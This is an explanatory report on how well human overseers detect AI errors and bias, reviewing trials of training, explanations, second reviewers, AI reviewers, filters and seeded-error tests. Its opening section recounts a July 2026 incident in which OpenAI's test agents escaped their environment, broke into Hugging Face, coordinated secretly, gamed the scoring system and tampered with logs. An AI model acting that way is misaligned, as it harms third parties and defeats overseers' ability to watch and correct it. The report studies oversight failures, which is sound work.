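In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of its AI agents. Some of the agents escaped the test environment, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and remained active there for four and a half days. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an evaluation organisation, later investigated the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed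 to work separately, used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July.

Signs of trouble appeared early. Within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test, and groups of them then spent days trying to get the automatic scoring system to accept it. An overseer who saw many supposedly isolated agents working together would have had good reason to stop the evaluation. But the break-in seems to have been discovered through security alarms at its target, Hugging Face. OpenAI then explained that the activity came from an evaluation.

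The amount of activity helps explain why people might not notice such a problem by reading. Hugging Face's security team later reconstructed about 17,600 hostile actions from its logs, or nearly three a minute on average. One person would struggle to follow that many, and the count excludes whatever else the agents were doing. People would have depended on automatic filters to find the relevant parts, as they do with the agent transcripts that AI companies collect. Some agents also tried to tamper with logs, so overseers need records that the systems they watch can't change.

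Overseers probably also had trouble interpreting what the agents did. An AI attacking a computer would be an obvious malfunction in most workplaces, but in a hacking test it is doing what the testers asked, so the overseer has to notice that the computer belongs to someone else. The agents' aim was also unclear at first. OpenAI initially reported that they had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In a later summary, Greenblatt puts more weight on their efforts to deceive the scoring system.

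The investigators' report on OpenAI's agents, posted on the website beSpacific (2026), is weaker evidence about human detection than the Tempe report. According to its opening, the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and set out to understand the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had defined the period that counted as part of the incident. To establish which precondition failed, an inquiry would also need to find out which alerts OpenAI's staff received, when they opened them and what they thought the alerts meant.

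### What incident reports leave out

A thorough investigation can show how a miss happened and rule out other explanations. In Tempe, the NTSB ruled out fatigue, inexperience and mechanical faults, and the gaze data narrowed the time of the failure to a few seconds. One such case is enough to prove that a form of oversight can fail in a particular way. In Detroit, for example, a written warning and a second opinion did not prevent a wrongful arrest.

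Incident reports can't show how often overseers miss problems, because ten published failures could be 10 misses out of 20 flaws or out of 10,000. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but nobody knows on how many of those trips an operator needed to step in. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Most of these encounters evidently ended safely, but there is no count of how many did so because an operator noticed the person and braked.

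Successful catches usually leave no public record. Charlotin's list will not include a lawyer who deletes an invented case before filing a brief, or a judge who refuses, without saying why, to sign a doubtful order. The 37 crashes and incidents that Uber recorded include one catch, but only because it ended in a collision. An operator saw an oncoming vehicle enter the test car's lane, took control, steered away and hit a parked car.

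Published incidents also leave out misses that nobody discovered. Every entry in Charlotin's list exists because someone eventually questioned a citation. A death will almost always lead to an inquiry, whereas an applicant who loses a few points because of a transcription fault may never find out. Published incidents therefore probably overrepresent sudden, visible harm compared with slow discrimination. Hindsight also makes the misses look more careless, because readers of a report already know which of 60 citations or thousands of log entries mattered.

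METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) states that monitoring systems in use at AI companies caught many instances of harmful behaviour by AI agents, although the systems varied in quality and agents could disable or fool them. The report is evidence that monitoring does not always fail, but it does not give the proportion of harmful behaviour that was caught. Automatic monitors, rather than people, may have made many of these catches.

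METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. Logs that also included problems staff caught before any harm occurred would give a fairer picture of what overseers can do, though they would still omit problems that nobody noticed.

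## Trials of training, displays and second reviewers

Incident reports can show why an overseer missed a fault, but finding out whether an aid would have helped requires a comparison. In the trials below, researchers gave people training, an extra display or a second reviewer, and the better-designed trials compared them with people who had no such help.

Rejecting an AI's answer counts here as flagging it. Where researchers published how often people rejected right and wrong answers, those rates give rough estimates of sensitivity (d') and criterion (c). Most aids changed the criterion, or how readily people rejected answers, more than sensitivity, or how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

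### Training

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly gave 36 Estonian school students either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

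| | Brief text | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 44% | 51% |
| Correct answers rejected | 19% | 37% |
| d' | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Only the rise in rejected correct answers was statistically significant. The longer text lowered students' criterion for rejecting answers and, if anything, made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They still felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. Students who deliberated longer tended to reject more wrong answers but also more correct ones.

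TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a page from a research project at Paderborn University, describes two experiments in which people classified images with AI advice that got worse during the session. Urging them to distrust the AI did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. This could happen if the warnings only made people more willing to reject advice, without helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

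Practice looks more promising. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 French pupils who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not. At the workshop, pupils practised checking whether a chatbot's answer met the goal of a task. Two days later, they solved six science problems with suggested prompts, half of which left out information the chatbot needed.

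The workshop group rejected 49 percent of the incomplete prompts and 26 percent of the complete ones, while the other group rejected 33 percent and 21 percent. The d' was about 0.6 with the workshop and 0.4 without, a difference that could be due to chance. But the workshop group was better at telling the chatbot's good answers from its poor ones, and that difference was statistically significant. After using an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent in the other group.

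This is tentative evidence of higher sensitivity. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the test.

Training can also cover the weaknesses of a particular model. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught 20 people where an older language model, GPT-3.5, tends to fail. Before and after the lesson, participants decided whether they would use the AI for each of the same 20 questions. Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at predicting when it would be wrong.

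An earlier study used the same lesson and found no improvement in the answers people gave with the AI's help. The two results are compatible, because people can recognise that an AI is probably wrong, which is most of what an overseer has to do, without knowing the right answer.

However, the benefit was uneven. Participants' accuracy in anticipating failures rose from 60 to 92 percent for elementary maths but fell from 64 to 12 percent for moral scenarios, apparently because they applied lessons to questions the lessons didn't fit. The study had no untrained group, and its published score doesn't separate sensitivity from the criterion.

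Better models may also have fewer error patterns that overseers can be taught. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school maths problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five, which covered 38 percent of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, which covered 11 percent, so even an overseer who had learned that type perfectly would have had no warning of the other 89 percent.

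The evidence on training people to notice discrimination is even thinner. Taking an implicit association test beforehand had no significant effect on how closely Americans followed a biased hiring AI.

### Explanations, sources and confidence scores

In principle, an explanation gives an overseer more to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with 308 American adults, who each answered eight hard factual questions with an AI's help. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

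| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Sources | 32% | 27% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Both | 23% | 20% | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The negative d' values mean that people rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible.

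Explanations mainly raised the criterion, which led people to accept more answers, both correct and wrong. Sources raised sensitivity, but only to slightly better than guessing. One reason may be that people opened none of the links in about three quarters of the cases that had them. When they opened one, they rejected 37 percent of the wrong answers and 18 percent of the correct ones, for a d' of about 0.6. When they opened none, d' was about zero, while the criterion was nearly the same as when they opened one. Reading the evidence probably helped, although people who chose to read it may have been more careful anyway.

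An explanation can reveal that an AI's answer is wrong. In one case, the AI answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, so the share was only about half. People rejected 17 percent of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 30 percent when it contradicted itself, so they still accepted most of the answers with contradictory explanations.

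Citations may persuade people even when they are misleading, as the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues suggested. Doctors who disagreed with the AI but thought a source supported it gave in more often not only to its wrong answers but also to its correct ones:

| Doctor's view of the sources | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source supports the AI | 92% | 66% | 1.0 | −0.9 |
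| At least one source does | 35% | 23% | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The difference is mostly in the criterion. Sensitivity also seems to have been lower when doctors saw support, but the table includes only 48 wrong answers, and nobody randomly assigned the doctors' views of the sources.

Other research gives little reason to expect that explanations reliably raise sensitivity. Berger and colleagues analysed 16 experimental conditions with explanations or similar aids, covering more than 50,000 decisions, and found no clear overall change in either quantity compared with plain advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

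A confidence score can help only if it is lower when the AI is wrong, and models differ greatly in this. When Chen and colleagues had language models check another AI's work, one model gave an average confidence of 94 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected correct work and 95 when it rightly accepted it. An overseer would learn almost nothing from those scores. Another model's confidence was 16 points lower when it was wrong, which could help an overseer decide what to recheck. None of the trials described here measured how much a useful confidence score helps people detect errors.

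### A dashboard that shows the worst-off group

To notice that a group is at a disadvantage, an overseer needs a display that combines many cases. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested one called FairAware, which shows how a job-recommendation system treats different groups of job seekers. They invented 10,000 job seekers and built in biases related to age, gender and language fluency.

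For each group, the dashboard shows four fairness measures, including the impact ratio, and combines them into an overall score. Users can change how much each measure counts. The home page displays the three groups that experience the most bias.

The participants were 35 human resources workers and 35 job seekers. After a tutorial, each chose the characteristic they thought most important and named the group that experienced the most bias. Forty-two of the 70 named the right group, 14 were wrong, and 14 gave unclear answers, typically writing "gender" instead of "female". The human resources workers did no better than the job seekers.

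Verheyden and colleagues found that participants who spent longer on the task were more likely to succeed. Neither participants' scores on a test of understanding nor their own ratings of how well they understood predicted success. The median test score was only 43 percent, even after participants had used the dashboard. Those who already knew about fairness metrics felt they understood the tool better, but their test scores were not significantly higher.

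Users probably didn't need to understand the measures for this task, because the dashboard had already done the comparison and they only had to read off the result. That is useful if an employee's job is to report the worst-off group to a specialist, but riskier if the employee also has to decide which measure matters or whether a gap is justified. The measures are easy to confuse. Even the paper says at one point that a high impact ratio indicates unfairness, which contradicts its own definition.

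The study can't show whether FairAware changed sensitivity or the criterion, because everyone had the dashboard and the data always contained a bias. Even in a fair system, some group will have the lowest score, so a user who has learned to name that group would raise a false alarm every time. A stronger trial would include people without the dashboard and a system with no bias.

The result for time also doesn't prove that employers could improve detection by allowing more time, since more conscientious people may have taken longer. Verheyden and colleagues recommend several short sessions rather than one long one, and brief quiz questions in the tool to catch misunderstandings.

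### Explanations of an AI's bias

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people decide more fairly when they can see how biased an AI is. Forty-eight Americans without relevant expertise decided whether to grant parole to candidates from a partly artificial dataset. The researchers took real criminal histories and assigned them equally to Black and white candidates and to men and women. The original records showed whether the person behind each history had reoffended.

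Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation and 32 with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's racial bias. The order of the three parts varied. The chart showed the size and direction of the bias and how much each piece of information, such as earlier crimes, contributed to it.

No real AI was involved. For every type of candidate, the recommendations were split equally between granting and denying parole, so they were right half the time and favoured no group. A random-number generator produced the charts, half of which showed low bias and half high bias.

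For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated the gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates and between men and women, ignoring its direction. The last row below is a new calculation of the average gap that luck alone would produce in someone who has no bias and is right 60 percent of the time:

| | Alone | AI advice | AI advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
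| Accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Gap by race | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap by sex | 24 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| Gap expected from luck | about 27 points | about 19 points | about 14 points |

Balanced advice shown with charts seems to have reduced the racial gap by 15 points, or more than half, compared with unaided decisions. Balanced advice alone accounted for about 10 of those points, and the charts added only 5 or 6. The paper's summary calls the improvement over balanced advice marginal.

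Even that improvement may not be real. One lucky guess changes the gap by 25 points when there are four candidates of each race, but by about 6 when there are 16. An unbiased person's gap would therefore shrink from one column to the next without any help. In all three parts, participants' gaps were no larger than luck would produce, so these figures don't show that the charts made anyone fairer, or even that participants were biased when they decided alone.

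Daish and colleagues report that the unequal numbers of decisions had no significant effect in a simulation they ran beforehand, but this result is hard to reconcile with the last row. A better test would use equally many decisions in each part and record which group came out ahead, so that luck cancels out across participants.

The charts also seem to have changed neither participants' sensitivity nor their criterion for rejecting the AI's advice. Participants agreed with the AI in 59 percent of decisions without charts and 57 percent with them. Combined with their accuracy, these rates give a d' of about 0.5 and a c of about 0.2 in both cases. Random charts contain no information about which recommendations are wrong, so they could hardly have improved sensitivity. When participants refused parole, they were right more often with the charts (63 percent, up from 53), but their overall accuracy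 stayed the same.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A person who settles on an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. But the comparison doesn't reveal mistakes that the person and the AI share, which were common in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed.

Answering first may also make people stubborn. When the AI contradicted them in those datasets, people mostly kept their own answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. This suggests that committing first lowers the criterion, but the analysis did not compare these people with others who saw the AI's answer first.

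*AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but this doesn't show which order helps doctors catch the AI's mistakes.

A chatbot's advice can also get worse when it has access to the person's own answer. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items in survival scenarios, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Their mistakes carried over into the AI's responses, which made both its advice and their final rankings worse. Training in how to prompt the AI reduced its direct copying of wrong rankings but did not stop the mistakes from spreading. An overseer who wants an independent comparison should therefore write down their judgment where the AI can't read it.

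### A second person

In theory, a second reviewer can raise sensitivity. Suppose two managers each have a d' of 1.5 and a c of 0 and make their mistakes independently. The employer can act when either manager flags a score or only when both do:

| | One manager | Either flags | Both flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 77% | 95% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 23% | 40% | 5% |
| d' | 1.5 | about 1.9 | about 1.9 |
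| c | 0 | −0.7 | 0.7 |

Adding a second manager increases sensitivity by the same amount under both rules, while the choice of rule determines the criterion. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches works like the rule in the middle column, since one person's objection is enough to stop a match. The increase in sensitivity is smaller if the two people tend to make the same mistakes.

Berger and colleagues studied a cheaper arrangement, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person decides only when they disagree. They simulated it by combining answers that people had already given without AI. On average, it was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than having one person take the AI's advice, and it did at least slightly better in all ten datasets. In cases of disagreement, the two arrangements compared like this:

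| | One person with AI advice | Second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers rejected | 80% | 47% |
| Correct AI answers rejected | 66% | 29% |
| d' | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| c | −0.6 | 0.3 |

Sensitivity hardly changed. Accuracy improved because the second person was much less inclined to reject the AI's answer, and the AI was usually right.

This arrangement was worse than the advised person at catching the AI's errors. It was 12 percentage points less accurate when the AI was wrong, though 10 points more accurate when the AI was right. If the AI is wrong in 23 percent of cases, the advised person is the better choice when letting a wrong answer through is more than about three times as harmful as overturning a correct one. The second person also never sees the cases where the first person and the AI make the same mistake.

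When the first person was among the weakest performers, a strong second person raised accuracy by 17 points compared with AI advice, while a weak one lowered it by one point. Experts could therefore concentrate on the disagreements, which made up 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task. But nobody in the simulation knew they were settling a disagreement, and a real expert who knew which answer came from the AI might decide differently.

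Human reviewers can also approve an AI's work at several stages. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, compared two versions of a system in which AI agents carry out social science research. Without human approval, 72 percent of studies had critical failures. The rate was 16 percent in the other version, where people approved the research question, the method and the decision to publish, and fixed code handled the data and statistics.

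Further runs suggested that the approvals and the fixed code each helped. But the experiment did not measure how the reviewers detected faults, so it can't show whether they were good at spotting faults or simply strict.

### AI reviewers

Software can check outputs before any person sees them. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, five language models did this in 19 tasks based on real customer reviews. In one task, a customer wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The models had to accept or reject an assistant's recommendation, which met either all of these conditions or all but one.

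The assistant gave either no account of its work, a four-step summary, a check of each condition, or a longer version that also claimed to have double-checked one condition. When the recommendation was wrong, it broke the condition the assistant claimed to have double-checked. In half the cases, each customer review was labeled with the restaurant it was about. The models made 4,551 usable judgments.

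They caught at least 99 percent of the planted errors at every level of detail, and in 98 percent of those catches they named the condition that the restaurant really broke. Even the false claim of double-checking did not fool them. But longer accounts led some models to reject more correct recommendations:

| Correct recommendations rejected | No labels: no account | No labels: longest account | Labels: no account | Labels: longest account |
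|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The two other models, both versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, changed much less. Without labels, their false-alarm rates rose from 22 to 30 percent and from 26 to 37 percent.

Without labels, the models' most common stated reason for rejecting correct work was that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labels eliminated this reason, but false alarms still rose with longer accounts in the three models in the table. These models often rejected a restaurant because no review confirmed that it met a condition, even though no review showed that it failed to meet it.

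Chen and colleagues conclude that longer accounts shifted the criterion without reducing sensitivity (d'). That fits the average of the five models but not the worst one, Qwen3-Next. Without labels, its d', estimated from the published figures, fell from about 2.2 with no account to 0.7 with the longest. Adding labels to the longest account brought it back to about 2.0. These estimates are uncertain because the model caught every error, so d' depends on how analysts correct for perfect scores.

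The hit rates were so high partly because each model was always given the evidence in a small set of excerpts, and only had to read them all and match them to the conditions. The experiment therefore shows that a confident account doesn't make these models ignore evidence they are given. It didn't test cases where the evidence was missing or hard to find.

Suppose an AI summary of an interview leaves out the applicant's best answer, and the reviewing model sees only the summary and a claim that the AI checked it against the recording. Nothing the reviewer sees contradicts that claim, so a detailed account of the check might be much more persuasive than in the restaurant task. Testing this would require errors whose evidence is missing from the reviewer's documents or deep within a long file.

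### What a filter hides from people

Many employers would use an AI reviewer as a filter, so that people see only the outputs it flags. Suppose a filter checks the 1,000 interview scores from the earlier example, of which 20 are flawed. It flags 90 percent of the flawed scores and 10 percent of the sound ones. The hiring manager, with a d' of 1.5 and a c of 0, then checks only the flagged scores:

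| | Manager checks everything | Manager checks flagged scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scores to check | 1,000 | 116 |
| Flawed scores among them | 20 | 18 |
| Flaws caught | about 15 | about 14 |
| False alarms | about 222 | about 22 |

The filter cuts the manager's work by nearly 90 percent and misses one or two flaws, which is a good trade-off. Flaws also make up a larger share of the scores the manager checks, which may make them easier to notice. A filter that rejected 96 percent of sound scores, as Qwen3-Next did in the worst case, would save almost no work.

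Even a skilled and careful manager cannot catch the two flaws that the filter misses. This matters most when people have evidence that the filter lacks. The child-protection workers in Pennsylvania corrected many wrong risk scores, probably because they had heard the caller and could read the family's file. A filter that relied on the same faulty data as the risk software could have passed those scores as sound, and workers who saw only flagged cases could not have corrected them.

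Filters for discrimination also depend on the definition of unfairness they are given. The monitor that Biewer and colleagues propose for university admissions uses a method they also apply to detecting software that cheats in diesel emissions tests. It looks for pairs of applicants who break this rule:

difference between their scores ≤ f(difference between the applicants)

The function f sets how far two applicants' scores may differ, given how much the applicants themselves differ. A stricter f produces more flags, so whoever chooses f sets the filter's criterion. In the paper's example, the university employee rejects applicants with low scores unless she finds a problem with the scoring. If she came to rely on the monitor, she would probably reject an unflagged low-scoring applicant without looking further, even if the score was unfair in a way the rule doesn't cover.

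Performance statistics can also leave out the flaws that a filter misses. If the filter in the hiring example caught only half of the 20 flaws, the manager would see 10 and catch about 8. An employer that measured performance on flagged scores alone would report a hit rate of 77 percent, although the filter and the manager together caught only 39 percent of the flaws.

To find out what the filter misses, people have to check some of the outputs it did not flag. In this example, a random sample of 100 unflagged scores would have about a 70 percent chance of containing at least one of the 10 missed flaws. With the better filter, which misses only two, the chance would be about 20 percent, so finding no flaws in the sample would be weak evidence that the filter had missed none.

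## Testing overseers with known errors

An employer can test an overseer by planting known flaws, called seeded errors, among the overseer's normal cases and counting how many the overseer catches. If flaws are rare, the employer can learn more this way than by spending the same effort rechecking a random sample of approved outputs, which will contain few misses. Airports have tested security staff this way for at least two decades.

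### Fake weapons in real luggage

Officers who inspect X-ray images of cabin bags almost never see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. An officer who suspects a weapon presses a button and immediately learns whether TIP added it. If so, the officer checks the image again without the fake, because the bag might also contain a real weapon. If not, staff search the bag.

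In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fake images that 728 officers saw over four years at a European airport. The airport aimed to add a fake to 2.9 percent of bags. It also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the officers, who caught the item in 79 percent of 1,184 tests. Officers whose hit rate on fake images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

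TIP scores therefore help identify who is better at finding real weapons, but they overstate how many real weapons people find. Officers caught a larger share of the fakes than of the smuggled items. Their average hit rate on fakes rose over the four years to around 90 percent, and they may have become more skilled or come to recognise the images. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least a tenth of them every year.

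Some fakes are also easy to recognise. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers to rate 600 images. About a third looked unrealistic, for example because a gun appeared to pass through another object or lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Among the fakes that the software had added to loose items in a tray, 65 percent looked unrealistic, compared with 8 percent of those in bags. An officer who learns to spot such signs could get a high score without being good at finding weapons.

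At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, TIP data also could not show how often officers raised false alarms. The system counted rejected bags that contained no fake, but officers had rejected many of these for other good reasons, such as too much liquid. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, the American researchers Monichetti and Snyder (2000) had earlier proposed measuring hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections for both fake and real threats.

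A testing programme also needs someone to check that it is running. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit of airport screening by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that managers had to review threat image projection (TIP) scores every month and send officers with low scores for more training. But nearly 14 percent of airports submitted no results in 2013. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the screening, said that TIP had been off for long periods at some airports because the software did not work with new X-ray machines. The TSA had no process for identifying airports that had not reported. It accepted GAO's recommendations to collect complete data and analyse them nationally.

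### Choosing which flaws to plant

In the hiring example, the employer could plant these flaws:

| Failure | Seeded error | Who should notice | What counts as a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate score | A strong interview with its score cut from 78 to 41 | Hiring manager | Flags the score before deciding |
| Incomplete summary | An AI summary without the applicant's best answer | Hiring manager | Flags the summary or asks for the recording |
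| Malfunction | All scores in a test dataset drop by eight points from the second week | Technician | Reports the drop |
| Discrimination | Every non-native speaker in a test dataset loses five points | Technician or compliance officer | Reports the gap and the group affected |

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that a seeded test measures detection only of the kinds of error it contains, so the choice of errors matters. For example, a manager who catches every garbled transcript may still miss omissions.

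Group-level discrimination doesn't show up in a single file, so the employer has to plant the whole pattern in the data the technician monitors. The pattern must also be large enough to distinguish from chance. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points and the dataset contains 20 native and 20 non-native speakers, chance will produce a gap of at least five points between the groups' average scores about half the time, so a technician who ignores such a gap has made no mistake. With 1,000 people in each group, a five-point gap is far too large to attribute to chance.

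Each dataset counts as one test, however many applicants it contains. A technician who reviews twelve datasets, three of them with a planted gap, has only three chances to detect one. Some of the other nine should contain gaps with a legitimate explanation, to show whether the technician reports every gap. Without them, the test would have the same weakness as the FairAware trial, where the data always contained a bias.

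Planting a deduction also avoids some of the dispute over fairness standards, because the employer knows that the five-point deduction had nothing to do with anyone's answers. But Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, ask whether a fairness monitoring tool is successful if it detects only one type of violation. The same doubt applies to human overseers, who may notice a sudden gap but not a long-standing one.

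### Making the flaws realistic

Errors that people invent for tests are often too obvious. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so easy that the AI models quickly reached the top of the scale, so Litvak made a harder one, partly by deleting important information. The best system then caught 71 of the 100 errors. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions.

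An employer can vary how hard the planted errors are to spot. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded planted errors from subtle to blatant and found that AI reviewers generally caught more of the blatant ones. Both experiments tested software, but grading errors this way would also be useful in testing people. If a manager catches 95 percent of blatant errors and 40 percent of subtle ones, the manager's overall detection rate depends mostly on how many of each the test contains.

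The best source of realistic flaws is probably the errors the system has already made. The employer can take errors that customers, applicants or auditors have reported and reproduce them in new files. These won't include errors that nobody has discovered. Before the test, colleagues who know the system well could try to tell the planted flaws from real ones. If they can, the planted flaws need to be made more realistic.

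### Running the test

The employer should spread the seeded errors at random through several weeks of normal work, so that overseers can't guess when one is coming. It can tell staff that seeded errors exist without revealing which files contain them. The officers at the European airport knew that TIP monitored their performance.

A test should record separately whether the overseer flagged the problem and what they did next. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the output of an AI system that assesses videos of teaching. They disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct outputs, which gives a sensitivity (d') of about 1.1. But they changed their own ratings about equally often whether the AI was wrong (21 percent of ratings) or right (17 percent), so one could have learned very little from those changes alone about what the experts had noticed.

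To measure false alarms, someone has to investigate flags on files without a seeded error, since some of these files will contain real flaws. This makes the test more expensive, but a hit rate means little without a false alarm rate.

An average time to detection leaves out the worst results, which are the errors nobody catches. If a manager catches 40 of 50 errors after an average of two hours and never notices the other ten, the average is still two hours. Reporting the share of all errors caught within an hour, a day and a week is more informative. For a malfunction, the employer can also count how many faulty outputs people accepted before someone reported the problem.

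Seeded errors must not harm anyone. The simplest safeguard is to use invented applicants, but even they can affect real people by taking a place on a shortlist or changing everyone else's rank. The employer should remove them before anyone makes a final decision. If the employer instead alters a real applicant's score, the software should hold that file and restore the correct score whether or not the manager notices the error. Seeded data must also stay out of the fairness statistics and any data the provider uses to retrain the system.

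After each case, overseers should learn what they caught and what they missed. However, they may read too much into this feedback. Buser and colleagues warn that an officer who learns that a bag contains no fake weapon may wrongly assume the bag is safe. Similarly, a hiring manager who flags a score and sees the message "not a test" could drop a justified concern. The message should therefore ask the manager to investigate the score as a possible real error.

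### What 40 out of 50 means

Suppose a manager catches 40 of 50 seeded errors. The estimated hit rate is 80 percent, but another 50 errors of the same kind might have given a different result. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson 95 percent interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught, n is the number of seeded errors and z is 1.96. For 40 out of 50, the interval runs from about 67 to 89 percent. It narrows slowly as the test grows:

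| Caught | Estimated hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 80% | 77% to 82% |

If the 50 errors include ten of each of five types, the employer can estimate the detection rate for any one type much less precisely than the average rate. The top row shows the uncertainty in a result of eight out of ten. Even if a technician reports all three planted group differences, the interval still runs from 44 to 100 percent.

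Small tests are also poor at comparing people. If one manager catches 40 of 50 errors and a colleague catches 34, chance could easily explain the difference. Buser and colleagues measured this problem using reliability, the share of the variation between officers' scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. They found that reliability increased with the number of images as a standard formula predicts:

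new reliability = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

where r is the current reliability and k is how many times longer the new test is. If 100 images give a reliability of 0.7, then 200 give about 0.82 and 400 give about 0.9. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory training. On average, that took 214 images per officer.

The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 also grew over time, from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the eighth. As nearly everyone's hit rate approached the maximum, the differences between officers shrank and became harder to measure. An employer should therefore replace seeded errors that almost everyone catches.

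Estimating sensitivity (d') requires enough sound cases as well as enough errors. In an example by Gan and Gan, people catch half of the errors and wrongly flag 5 percent of sound cases. A test with 100 errors and 100 sound cases then estimates d' with a standard error of about 0.25, so the 95 percent interval extends about 0.5 on either side of the estimate. Adding 300 sound cases reduces the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of false alarms.

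### How seeding changes the work

Seeded errors raise the base rate of flaws. If N real scores contain F flaws, adding S seeded errors changes the rate from F/N to (F + S)/(N + S). For the 1,000 interview scores with 20 real flaws, adding 50 seeded errors raises it from 2 percent to 6.7 percent.

A sensible overseer will respond by flagging more readily. The next table applies the earlier formula for the best criterion to a manager with a d' of 1.5, assuming that a miss is as bad as 49 false alarms and that the manager adjusts perfectly to the new base rate:

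| Seeded errors added to 1,000 scores | Base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 77% | 23% |
| 10 | 3% | 85% | 32% |
| 50 | 6.7% | 94% | 53% |
| 200 | 18% | 99% | 80% |

The manager's ability to tell flawed scores from sound ones is the same in every row, but a test with 50 seeded errors would give a hit rate of 94 percent for someone who normally catches 77 percent. Real people probably adjust less than this, but the test would still overstate their normal hit rate, which is a good reason to report d' alongside it.

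Airports want this effect because people tend to miss rare targets. As long as airports keep inserting fakes, the higher hit rate reflects how officers normally perform. An employer that plants errors for one month a year can't assume that the result holds for the other eleven. Permanent seeding also produces more false alarms. In the row with 50 seeded errors, the manager raises about 520 instead of 222, which adds roughly 50 hours of checking at ten minutes each.

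A lower seeding rate changes the work less, but testing takes longer. If 3 percent of the files contain a seeded error, a manager has to review about 1,600 real applicants to encounter 50 seeded errors. Few managers see that many applicants in a year. Smaller employers would have to pool results from several managers, which would show how well the department detects errors but not how well each person does.

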